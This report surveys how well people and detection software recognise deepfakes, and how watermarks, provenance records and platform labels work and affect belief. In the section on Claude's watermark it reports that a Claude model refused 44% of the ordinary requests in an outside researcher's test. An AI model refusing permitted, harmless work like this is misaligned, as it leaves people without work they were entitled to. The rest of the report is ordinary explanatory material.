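People judging deepfakes by eye or ear do little better than guessing. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5%. The 95% confidence interval is 48.9% to 62.1%, so the average could be no better than chance. Accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text, but the intervals are too wide for a reliable ranking. Help such as training with feedback or advice from software raised accuracy to 65%.

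*Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), a newer analysis of 36 studies of still faces, found a similar average accuracy of 56.1%, which was above chance. People recognised genuine faces more often than fake ones. Both averages include fakes from older software, so they are only a partial guide to how well people can detect fakes now.

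### People and the current video generators

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of short videos of people speaking in public. It contains 271 genuine clips and 2,420 synthetic ones from seven recent generators. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched some of the clips without sound. They correctly identified 76.0% of the genuine clips but only 52.6% of the fakes.

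The volunteers could tell fake clips from genuine ones to some extent, since they called 52.6% of the fakes "fake" but only 24% of the genuine clips. The researchers call 52.6% near chance, and the paper's subtitle is "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", but people who were only guessing would call both kinds of clip "fake" equally often. With equal numbers of each, the volunteers would judge about 64% of clips correctly. Their *d′*, which measures how well people separate genuine from fake, was about 0.8, compared with 1.3 for an earlier collection of face swaps and talking heads.

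LTX 2.3, an open-source model, made clips from the first frame of a genuine video. Volunteers called only 25.2% of these clips fake, about the same share as for genuine footage, but they caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine. Because a forger needs only one generator that fools people, the average over all seven generators offers limited reassurance.

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, had tested an earlier LTX model on 87 viewers, who recognised 79% of the clips it had animated from still pictures. The scenes and viewers were different, but the contrast suggests that a visible weakness can disappear quickly. The 87 viewers recognised only 43% of the clips that Google's Veo 3 had made from text, and wrongly called about half of the genuine nature scenes AI-generated.

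In a larger test, reported in *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 973 Americans judged silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Their accuracy was 62.5%. On average they predicted a score of 62%, but they ranked themselves about 13 percentile points too high compared with other people. Those who were overconfident in their individual judgements were more willing to share the clips, although the study can't show that overconfidence was the reason.

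### Is the voice artificial, and is it the right person?

Whether a recording contains synthetic speech is a separate question from whether the named person really said the words. A human impressionist can forge a politician's statement without any synthetic speech, and an authorised translation in the politician's cloned voice is synthetic but not a forgery.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested both abilities. They cloned the voices of 220 Americans with software from ElevenLabs, whose product was also used to make the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some voices might be artificial.

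When listeners heard a genuine voice paired with its clone, they said the two were the same person about 80% of the time. The typical listener gave that answer for only 11% of pairs in which two different people with similar voices spoke, so a general tendency to answer "same" does not explain the result. In the other experiment, 300 listeners heard single clips and said whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly judged 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the genuine voices.

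Listeners did better with longer clips, but the clips averaged only about five seconds, compared with 40 seconds for the New Hampshire message. The voices also belonged to strangers. People who have heard a president speak for years may notice an odd rhythm or phrase, so the experiment may understate how well they would recognise a clone of a famous politician. The figures are probably a better guide for little-known candidates.

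Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, compared clones of real people with generic AI voices that imitate nobody. The table shows how often British listeners, 50 in each experiment, called each kind of voice human:

| Experiment | Genuine voices | Clones | Generic AI voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine and generic | 81% | – | 41% |
| Genuine and cloned | 62% | 58% | – |
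| All three together | 72% | 70% | 39% |

Listeners could hear that the generic voices were artificial, but they could hardly distinguish the clones from genuine speech (*d′* of 0.10 and 0.13). Each voice spoke one sentence, and the researchers had removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from all the recordings, including the genuine ones. Those sounds might have helped listeners recognise real speech, so the result shows what a careful forger could achieve with a short clip.

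All three experiments used the same genuine recordings, yet listeners called 81% of them human when the fakes were easy to recognise and only 62% when the fakes were convincing. Better fakes can therefore make people doubt genuine speech.

This may help explain a change that *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports in an online listening game. In 2021, players correctly judged 72.9% of fake clips and 72.7% of genuine ones. In the 2026 version, with 1,768 players and 138 speech systems, the figures were 71.2% and 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of all recordings but are no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech.

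Greater suspicion alone does not quite explain the figures. If players had kept their 2021 ability and only become more suspicious, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes. They caught 71%, so the new fakes were also harder to tell from genuine speech. The drop of nearly nine points may not apply to the public, because the players chose to take part and at least some of the genuine recordings were new. It is still consistent with the danger that genuine evidence will become less convincing.

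Recordings that mix genuine and synthetic speech may be even harder to detect. If a forger changes a few words of a real speech, most of what listeners hear is authentic. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) notes that most studies find accuracy between 60% and 80%, but one study of partly fake recordings found 16%.

### How detection software works

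*Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies* (Norman and Farid, 2025) divides video detectors into data-based, artifact-based and identity-based types. Developers build a data-based detector by training a neural network on many clips labelled genuine or fake, from which it learns statistical traces that separate the two. Some video detectors score individual frames and average the results, while others analyse how the picture changes from frame to frame.

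Synthetic speech has its own traces. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) reports that speech systems may switch to a different accent on rare words. They also tend towards an average voice, which smooths away the effects of an individual speaker's throat and mouth. However, developers of data-based detectors do not choose which traces the network learns. If all the fakes in the training data have a lower resolution than the genuine clips, the network may learn to detect low resolution.

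Artifact-based detectors check for a particular kind of error. For example, speakers close their lips to say "p", "b" and "m", so software can compare the mouth with the sound and flag a clip if they do not match. This test can expose a video in which someone has changed the speaker's words, but it can also flag an honestly dubbed interview.

Identity-based detectors compare a clip with genuine recordings of the person it appears to show. *Referee* (2025) describes a system that converts the face and voice in each recording into numbers and compares them. In training, the developers treat every forgery as a different person, however close the likeness. This comes closer to testing whether the named person is speaking, and it might also expose a human impressionist. The method is more useful for well-known politicians, who are already the subject of most detection research, than for a local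 candidate with few public recordings.

Norman and Farid's own method needs no reference recording. It measures how much a face's identity varies within one video, because a swapped face may vary more than a real one, or too little when the software fails to reproduce strong expressions.

### Accuracy, false positive rate and AUC

Most detectors give each clip a score, and the user chooses a threshold above which a clip counts as fake. The true positive rate is the share of fakes that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of genuine clips that it flags. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more fakes through.

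A detector's accuracy, the share of items it classifies correctly, depends on the mix of real and fake items in the test. *VendorBench-100* (2026) uses an image set that is 79% fake, so a program that calls every image fake would be 79% accurate without being able to tell real images from fake ones.

Researchers therefore often report the AUC, or area under the curve, which does not depend on that mix or on a threshold:

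AUC = probability that a random fake scores higher than a random genuine clip

An AUC of 1 means that every fake scores higher than every genuine clip. At 0.5 the scores are no better than chance, and below 0.5 genuine clips tend to score higher than fakes. A detector with a respectable AUC can still perform poorly in practice, because users can tolerate only a few false positives. On the political videos discussed below, one detector with an AUC of 0.78 caught 36% of fakes when researchers limited false positives to 5%.

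### Deepfake-Eval-2024: material from real circulation

Many detectors scored almost perfectly on the academic collections with which their developers tested them. To find out how they would cope with material people actually encounter, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024. Users of social media and of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service, had flagged every item as possibly fake. The first two rows of the table average the AUCs of three open-source detectors for each medium:

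| | Video | Audio | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on the earlier test collections | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| AUC on circulating material | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy of the best commercial detector | 78% | 89% | 82% |

The open-source detectors were close to useless on circulating material. Chandra and colleagues then retrained them on 60% of the new collection and tested them on the rest. The best video detector reached 75% accuracy and the best audio detector 86%, close to the commercial products, which suggests that much of the commercial advantage comes from better training data. Background music, which forgers often add, still lowered the audio detectors' accuracy by about 18%, and these detectors also did worse on languages other than English.

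These results do not show how detectors would perform on ordinary posts, because users mostly submitted items they could not judge themselves. But the researchers also left out everything they could not label with confidence, which made the test easier. The result for commercial audio detectors is probably too favourable, because the team labelled a recording of unclear origin as fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed.

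### CivicBench: political video in 2026

CivicBench, which Cakiroglu and colleagues released in November 2026, tests detectors on political scenes such as speeches, press briefings and protests. Eight open video generators produced 10,800 clips of invented politicians from the same 1,350 descriptions. The 2,632 genuine clips come from sources such as the White House, the US Senate, the Kremlin and recordings of demonstrations. Because the politicians do not exist, sharing the fakes does not spread forgeries of real people.

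Six published detectors, which the researchers did not retrain on political video, had AUCs between 0.45 and 0.78. With thresholds set so that they wrongly flagged 5% of the real clips in the test, they caught between 1% and 36% of the fakes. The researchers' own detector, Tau-Anchor, had an AUC of 0.94 and caught 78%.

An organisation has to set a detector's threshold before it knows what material it will receive. The researchers therefore also tested the detectors with the thresholds from training, which were set to flag 5% of genuine clips as fake. The published detectors flagged 10.6% to 15.1% of genuine political clips and 15.9% to 25.9% of videos from the US State Department. Tau-Anchor flagged 6.4% of the genuine political clips, close to the 5% target.

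Differences in compression could have made the test too easy, because a detector might recognise how a file was stored instead of how the picture was made. To check this, Cakiroglu and colleagues shrank 924 genuine clips and compressed them once, as they would a generated clip. No detector's AUC changed by more than 0.05. This rules out that shortcut, but the check does not reproduce what happens to a video that people download, crop and forward several times.

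Tau-Anchor also performed well on four generators that had produced none of its training data, with an AUC of 0.96. Its detection rate still varied by generator, from 59% for LTX-Video to almost 100% for SANA-Video. On a separate set of official statements from DF26, its AUC fell to 0.72, while no published detector exceeded 0.46. A detector's score on one collection, even a political one, is therefore a poor predictor of its score on another.

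The DF26 team found the same problem with nine detectors, all trained on a collection from 2019. Their AUCs were 0.76 to 0.94 on older kinds of fakes but 0.44 to 0.70 on the new clips. When the team retrained the best detector on clips from one recent generator, its AUC for Veo 3.1 rose from 0.77 to 0.96, but its AUC for Kling 3.0 fell slightly. Training the detector on another generator's clips made it worse on average. Developers need to keep adding new fakes to the training data, and they cannot assume that training on one new generator's clips will help a detector recognise fakes from others.

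Software can still detect fakes that people miss. The LTX 2.3 clips that viewers could not tell from real footage were among the easier ones for several detectors to identify, with AUCs of about 0.8.

CivicBench's fakes are entirely synthetic scenes, mostly about two seconds long, so the results do not show whether Tau-Anchor would catch other important kinds of forgery, such as real footage in which someone has changed only the mouth and the words. Cakiroglu and colleagues also found that deliberately altering a clip can make detectors miss fakes or flag genuine footage, and that Tau-Anchor resists this better than the other detectors but not completely.

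### Why most flagged clips may be genuine

Even a very good detector can produce mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 clips are fake, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of the fakes and 95% of the genuine clips. It flags 95 fakes, but also 495 of the 9,900 genuine clips, so only 16% of the 590 flagged clips are fake.

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the general formula. If *p* is the share of clips that are fake, *T* the true positive rate and *F* the false positive rate, then

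share of flags that are correct = *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

When 1% of clips are fake, lowering a detector's false positive rate helps far more than catching the last few fakes. If a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine clips, about 48% of the clips it flags are fake. On CivicBench, Tau-Anchor caught 78% of fakes and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine clips. If 1% of clips were fake, those rates would make about 14% of its flags correct.

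Checking only suspicious clips changes the calculation. The table keeps the detector at 95% and supposes that fact-checkers or users first pick out some of the 10,000 clips, including 80 of the 100 fakes:

| Clips tested | Fakes among them | Fakes flagged | Genuine clips flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 800 suspicious clips | 80 | 76 | 36 | 68% |
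| 160 very suspicious clips | 80 | 76 | 4 | 95% |

The detector is the same in every row. With selection, 20 fakes never reach it, so the total caught falls from 95 to 76. The last column is also somewhat optimistic, because genuine clips that look suspicious may be blurred, cropped or badly recorded, and the detector may wrongly flag them more often. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the 80 genuine clips in the last row, 83% of its flags would be correct.

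A platform that scans every upload will get far more false alarms per fake than a newsroom checking a shortlist. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) suggested that fewer than one video in a million might be a deepfake. At that rate, the 95% detector would flag about 50,000 genuine videos for each fake, though fakes are surely more common now.

### From a score to a verdict

The chance that a clip is fake can differ from a detector's score of "95% fake", because it also depends on how common fakes are among similar clips, which nobody knows exactly, and on whether the detector's error rates hold for that kind of clip. If two detectors were trained on the same data, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both may make the same mistake.

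A low score from a detector does not prove that a clip is authentic, since the clip may come from a generator the detector was not trained on. A correct positive result reveals little about who made the clip or why. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* recommends using detectors to prompt a closer look when no better record of a file's origin survives. Chatbots are a poor substitute for a dedicated detector, as they often failed to recognise even their own images in the Brennan Center's tests.

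Journalists and fact-checkers usually start by checking where a clip came from. Deepfake-Eval-2024 labelled its collection in much the same way. It used reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of a picture online, and searched for the quoted words or a description of the event. It then judged whether the source was trustworthy and compared excerpts with full-length footage. It also consulted published fact-checks and looked for signs of fakery, such as impossible anatomy or lips that did not match the sound. If none of this settled the question, it labelled the item "unknown".

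The team's leader rechecked about a tenth of the items and disagreed with 7% to 9% of the labels. Most of these disagreements were about whether to call something "unknown", and at most 2.1% were between "real" and "fake". Chandra and colleagues infer that trained analysts are at least 90% accurate, but two analysts can agree and both be wrong if they trust the same mistaken source. Still, analysts who research a clip's history have evidence that viewers in an experiment never get.

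This method works best when a forger has altered existing footage, because the original may still be online. If the scene is wholly synthetic, reporters have to check whether the event happened, for instance by finding out where the politician was that day and whether anyone else filmed it. A supposedly secret recording of a private conversation is even harder to check, because the only witnesses may be the people it implicates. AFP's fact-checkers needed about six hours to reach a verdict on the Slovak recording.

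## Watermarks, provenance records and labels: how they work and what tests show

Fact-checkers could reach a verdict much faster if every AI tool marked its output. A watermark is a statistical signal hidden in the content, and a provenance record is signed data attached to the file. Platforms can use either to decide which posts should carry a label, a visible notice about the use of AI. But forgers can choose tools that leave no mark, platforms miss many marks, and a forgery can still influence people who have seen its label.

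### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, then picks one at random, favoring those with higher scores. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a way to leave a pattern in these picks. Software combines a secret key with the preceding text and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then adds a small bonus, *δ*, to the score of every green token before the model picks. The lists change at every step, so no word is always green, and a reader without the key doesn't notice the pattern.

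The bonus multiplies a green token's weight by *e*^*δ*, which is about 2.7 when *δ* is 1. Suppose a model has written "The minister's speech was" and would normally continue with "long" 55% of the time, "dull" 30% and something else 15%. If only "dull" is green, the bonus raises its chance to about 54%. The bonus has less effect when one word is almost certain, so predictable text carries a weak watermark. After "The capital of France is", "Paris" may have a 99% chance. If "Paris" is red, the bonus raises the combined chance of all the green words from 1% to less than 3%.

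To check a passage, software with the key reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens. The standard score, as given in *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026), is

*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the passage, *g* is the number of green ones, and *γ* is the share of the vocabulary on the green list at each step. Text written without the key should contain about *γT* green tokens by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count in such text. For a passage of 200 tokens with *γ* = 0.5, the expected count is 100 and the denominator is √50, or about 7.1. If the software counts 130 green tokens, *z* is 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2.

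A checker that requires *z* to exceed 4 should wrongly flag about 30 in every million unmarked, human-written texts, compared with 50,000 for a detector that wrongly flags 5%. The real number is somewhat higher, because the formula treats each token as an independent coin toss, which is only approximately true. In *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025), simulations of the *z*-score produced more false positives than the theory predicts.

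The test is much stronger on long passages. If 65% of the tokens are green, as in the example, *z* is only 2.1 for a passage of 50 tokens but 8.5 for one of 800. Every's *Claude's Text Watermark, Explained* (2026) gives an example of a paragraph in which eight words could easily have been different. Seven of the eight match the key in the marked version, and four match in the ordinary one. Someone writing without the key would match seven or more about 3.5% of the time, so a single paragraph like this is weak evidence, and a short social media post is a poor candidate for this kind of test.

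### Claude's watermark and its critics

Google DeepMind developed a different method, SynthID-Text, for its Gemini models. It changes only how the model samples its words, according to *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024). The software draws several candidates according to the model's usual probabilities, then runs a knockout tournament among them, in which the key and the preceding words decide the winners. Averaged over all possible keys, each word is chosen about as often as it would be without the watermark.

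Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text to comply with the EU AI Act. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the mark applies worldwide because the company has no lasting way to limit it to one region, and it contains nothing that identifies the user. Anthropic also reports that when Google watermarked some of Gemini's answers, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly between marked and unmarked answers.

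Critics objected that the watermark could make human work look AI-generated. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate their own drafts could end up watermarking them. Anthropic replies that a proofread text keeps nearly all of its author's words, so the few corrections may not be detectable. But the model chooses every word of a translation, so a genuine speech that a politician's staff translated with Claude would carry the watermark throughout.

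According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risks, OpenAI had developed a text watermark but held it back, partly because it might stigmatise people who write in a second language and use AI for help. OpenAI also doubted that the watermark would withstand tampering. The company extended its marking to text in the EU in October 2026.

Another complaint was that no tool for checking the mark had been published at launch (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*). Anthropic has since opened a private preview of one to regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers and researchers, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, but ordinary voters still cannot check a text themselves. Anthropic has also added watermarks to older models, though some of these may not apply them reliably under certain settings.

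Outsiders without the key have trouble showing even that a model's watermark exists. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) asked Claude to write a number and then choose one of four fruits. With a watermark like Anthropic's, the digits just before the choice should affect which fruit the model picks. Ten versions of an established test found no effect in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. A redesigned test with 40-digit numbers found a large effect in Fable and very little in two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet marked.

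The formal result was still inconclusive, because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused more often for some numbers than for others. After Anthropic watermarked one of the two comparison models, that model showed an effect of the same size, with no refusals. That is fairly good evidence of a real watermark. But an unmarked open model tested in a similar way also favoured different fruits after different digits, so the test cannot replace a check with the key.

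A text watermark would have been only modestly useful against the Iranian "Bogus Bylines" operation, which used ChatGPT to revise columns attributed to invented journalists. An American editor who detected the watermark would have learned that AI had worked on the text, but not that the writer did not exist. Many honest contributors also use AI to revise their work.

### SynthID in pictures and sound

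*SynthID-Image* (2025) describes a way to watermark images in which an encoder makes tiny changes to a finished picture and a matching decoder looks for them. Because the picture is already complete, the encoder can mark the output of any generator. Google also watermarks audio and video. OpenAI adopted SynthID for images and, in July 2026, for audio, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

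Meta has its own watermark, Content Seal, and TikTok combines invisible watermarks with provenance records. The European broadcasters' association EBU (2026) reviewed the companies' checking tools in summer 2026 and found that each recognised only content from its own company's products. A fact-checker therefore has to try several tools on a suspicious clip, and if none finds anything, the clip may still come from another generator. OpenAI's tool could not check video. Reuters found in July that Meta's tool missed some of Meta's own images after a common kind of edit.

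In August 2026 Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 providers of generative AI. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detector, although new laws in California and the EU required one. Of the detectors available, only one recognised every test image from its own company's generator.

### Provenance records, from the camera to the screen

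The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Records that follow this standard are publicly called Content Credentials.

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard. The camera calculates a hash, a short number that serves as a fingerprint of the image data. It uses a private key to sign the hash and details such as the time and the device, then attaches the result to the file. When an editor crops the picture, the editing software adds a new signed entry that describes the change and refers to the camera's entry. An AI generator can also attach an entry recording that it created the image.

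A website or checking tool then uses a public certificate to confirm who signed each entry. It recalculates the image's hash and compares it with the latest signed one. If someone has changed the image without recording the change, the hashes do not match. If they match, the website can show the viewer the file's history.

A valid record proves that the holder of a particular key made those statements and that nobody has altered the file since. It does not prove that the scene was genuine, because a camera will sign a photograph of a staged event. It also does not protect against a false caption like the one in the Austrian experiment on Ursula von der Leyen. The record's reliability also depends on whether the signing company tells the truth and keeps its key safe.

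A missing provenance record reveals almost nothing about whether a file is authentic. Most cameras don't create one, most older files lack one, and *SynthID-Image* notes that metadata, the part of a file that holds the record, is often lost by accident. A newspaper that published only pictures with complete records would have to reject many authentic ones from witnesses. OpenAI therefore combines records, which can hold more detail, with watermarks, which are more likely to survive.

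Neither watermarks nor provenance records protect against a forger who takes some care, because people can deliberately remove both. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, which the public can download, also controls the software around it and can choose not to mark its output. Several of the voice and video generators now available are open-weight. Marks are more useful against careless forgers. The acquaintance who made the fake Biden recording for Steve Kramer used a commercial service, and such a service can mark every file by default.

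Marks could help someone discredit genuine evidence. If a newspaper uses an AI tool to sharpen a real photograph of a politician taking a bribe, the file may carry an AI mark. The politician could then point to the mark and call the picture fake, although the mark shows only that an AI tool processed the picture.

### Do platforms keep the records and label AI content?

For most people, a mark matters only if a platform reads it and displays a label. Indicator tested this in autumn 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms. Only 169 of them, about a third, received a correct label. In March 2026 Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. An analysis by the press standards body IPTC (2026) explains many of the misses:

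| Platform | AI content labelled, March 2026 | Known reason for missing labels |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Did not read the photo tag that Meta uses |
| Pinterest | 67% | Could not interpret Google's C2PA records |
| YouTube | About 50% | Did not read Meta's tag |
| TikTok | About 33% | Did not read Meta's tag |
| Instagram | 14% | Did not read C2PA records, which Google and OpenAI use |

LinkedIn scored two-thirds because it recognised everything from two of the three companies and nothing from the third. The companies could fix these compatibility failures. All five platforms except Instagram had improved since the first audit.

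The audits were an easy test, because the files came straight from major companies' generators and nobody tried to hide their origin. The platforms would presumably miss a larger share of deliberate forgeries. The scores also depend on which generators the audits used. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube would have scored 100% on an audit that used only OpenAI's output.

A platform that can read a provenance record may not keep it. In a Washington Post test reproduced by the AI Incident Database, no platform preserved the Content Credentials of an AI-generated video or let users see them. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to click to open. A journalist who later downloaded the clip from any of the platforms would have had no record to examine.

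In November 2026, X began testing automatic labels for posts that may be AI-generated (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). Software that estimates from a post's content whether it is AI-generated can label fakes that have no watermark or provenance record, but it will also mislabel some genuine pictures.

The same weakness affects an estimate of AI use in ordinary advertising. Rijo (2026) describes a study by Resemble AI, which sells detection software. The company flagged 3,379 ad files from 509 brands on Facebook and Instagram as using AI, and only two of those files disclosed it. The flagged files were about one in 11 of those checked, which implies a total of about 37,000, so a false positive rate of 5% would produce more than half of the flags. The study is therefore weak evidence of how many advertisers use AI, though it is decent evidence that they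 rarely disclose it.

### What labels do to belief and sharing

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images that had circulated online. Some people saw a post without a label, and others with one of several labels. All the labels reduced belief in the post's claim. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, "manipulated" by 0.27, and a "false" label citing independent fact-checkers by 0.23. In the second, a label stating that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34.

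An effect of 0.14 is small, and the "AI-generated" label did not significantly change people's willingness to share, like or comment on the post. In the first experiment, the labels that did not mention AI reduced both sharing and liking. People may share an image because it is funny or supports their side, and learning how it was made does not change that.

Every image in these experiments was misleading, so greater disbelief was always an improvement, but AI labels are also applied to honest material. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that the labels made people doubt both true and false headlines, because readers assumed that AI had written the whole story. A campaign that labels an authorised translation of its candidate's speech may therefore lose some credibility that a dishonest rival would keep by omitting the label.

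Research on fact-checking has found that when a platform marks some false stories, people become more inclined to believe the false stories it has not marked. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. If AI labels work the same way, labels on some posts could make an unlabeled forgery more believable.

When platforms label few misleading images, a small rise in belief in the unlabelled ones would cancel the labels' benefit. Suppose a platform labels 14 of 100 misleading AI images, as Instagram's rate implies, and each label lowers belief by 0.14 standard deviations. Average belief across all 100 would be unchanged if belief in each of the 86 unlabelled images rose by just 0.02 standard deviations, an effect too small for experiments of this size to detect. At LinkedIn's rate of two-thirds, the rise would have to be 0.28. Labels are therefore much less likely to increase belief overall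 when platforms apply them consistently.

But *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which warnings about AI made people trust other content less, whether it was true or false. Whether people treat an unlabelled post as checked or as suspect may depend on how complete they think the labelling is.

### Warned viewers who still rely on the fake

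A label could be much blunter than "AI-generated". Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested a warning that the next video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". The first two experiments, with 450 Americans in total, used a video of a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admitting that he had taken a bribe. The third, with 223 people in Britain, used a video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat.

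Clark and Lewandowsky also filmed genuine versions with actors reading the same scripts. For comparison, some participants in the first two experiments saw a version of the Carter video in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession. The table shows how many people in the last two experiments thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason:

| Video | No warning | General warning that deepfakes exist | Warning that this video is a deepfake |
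|---|---|---|---|
| Carter, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Carter, genuine | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 87.5% | – | 56.0% |
| Influencer, genuine | 83.3% | – | 78.9% |

Of those who heard the slot machine instead of the confession, 10.4% gave that answer. On a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), average ratings of Carter were 2.14 after the deepfake without a warning, 0.62 after the deepfake with the specific warning, and −0.29 after the slot machine version. The warning therefore removed about 63% of the deepfake's effect on these ratings.

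In the second experiment, 47 participants saw one of the two warnings and then said the video was a deepfake, but 21 of them still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty. A voter could likewise hold a forged confession against a candidate even after reading and believing a label saying it is fake.

The fictional setting weakens this conclusion. Participants knew almost nothing about Carter except what was in the video, and some may have treated the confession as part of the story they were supposed to judge. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they cannot rule this out. The groups were also small, with 34 to 40 people watching each version of the Carter deepfake in the second experiment.

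Spearing, Clark, Lewandowsky and colleagues repeated the test in two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. In their deepfake, a supposed witness on a podcast accused a fictional politician of causing a hit-and-run accident. A specific warning reduced belief in his guilt by about 0.76 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.50 in the second (calculated from the published test statistics). Warned viewers still believed more strongly in his guilt than people who had not seen the video.

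In the second experiment, some participants also heard a voice-over describing the witness as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Together with the warning, this removed only about half of the deepfake's effect. The larger samples make it unlikely that the earlier result was due to chance, but the politician was again fictitious. Voters may find it easier to disregard an accusation they have been warned is fake when it concerns a real politician they know well.

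The experiments made warnings easier to notice than real platforms do. Spearing and colleagues showed their warnings alone on the screen for at least five seconds before the video started, whereas a small label under a post is easy to miss.

Wrongly labeling a genuine video as a deepfake can lead people to disregard it. Labeling the real Carter confession a deepfake cut the share of people who relied on it from 89.7% to 65.8%. Published detectors wrongly flagged more than a tenth of genuine political clips in CivicBench, so a platform that turned their scores directly into firm warnings would sometimes protect a guilty politician.

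### Warning in advance or correcting afterwards

Platforms and election officials can warn people in general terms before any forgery appears, warn them about a particular forgery just before they watch it, or correct it afterwards. The table compares the effects of the general warning, the specific warning and the simple label, each measured within a single session. The experiments measured different things, so the figures are only a rough guide to which method works best.

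| Intervention | Change in belief or perceived guilt (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| "AI-generated" label on a misleading image (Wittenberg and colleagues) | −0.14 |
| Specific warning before a deepfake (Spearing and colleagues) | −0.76 and −0.50 |
| General warning before a deepfake (Clark and Lewandowsky) | −0.95 |
| The same general warning before a genuine video | −0.60 |

General warnings reduced belief in the genuine video too, and didn't make participants any more likely to call the deepfake a deepfake. These results match the earlier experiments on alarm about deepfakes. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against using general warnings at all.

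People struggle to find a deepfake even when they know one is present. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British experiment in which 21.6% of participants correctly picked the deepfake from five videos, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Media literacy lessons have had mixed results. Clark and Lewandowsky cite studies in which such lessons made people less willing to share a deepfake or less influenced by it, and others in which the lessons reduced trust in online news without reducing deception.

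Corrections after exposure avoid some of this problem because each addresses a single claim. But their results are also mixed. In the experiments on political deepfakes, fact-checks helped a fictitious politician far more than real ones. Corrections may work better when combined with an earlier caution. Spearing and colleagues describe an experiment with a misleading AI-generated article in which a caution that AI makes mistakes had no effect by itself, but the caution and a later correction together eliminated the article's influence.

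There is little evidence on how long these effects last. The experiments in the table did not question people again days later. A deepfake's damage can fade within a week, so a correction may matter most in the first few days. A media literacy campaign that runs months before an election depends on voters remembering the lesson.

In a real election the choice also depends on timing, because a specific warning is possible only after someone has identified the forgery. Facebook flagged the Šimečka recording on the day it appeared. The warning could still help people who came across the recording later, but many had already heard it and needed a correction.

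The content of a correction may matter as much as its timing. Spearing and colleagues suggest that their participants kept relying on the accusation because without it they had no one to blame for the accident. If so, a candidate who calls a recording fake should also show voters what really happened, for example by releasing the full speech from which the forger took a clip, so that they have something to believe instead.

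## Election deepfake laws in the United States and the court rulings on them

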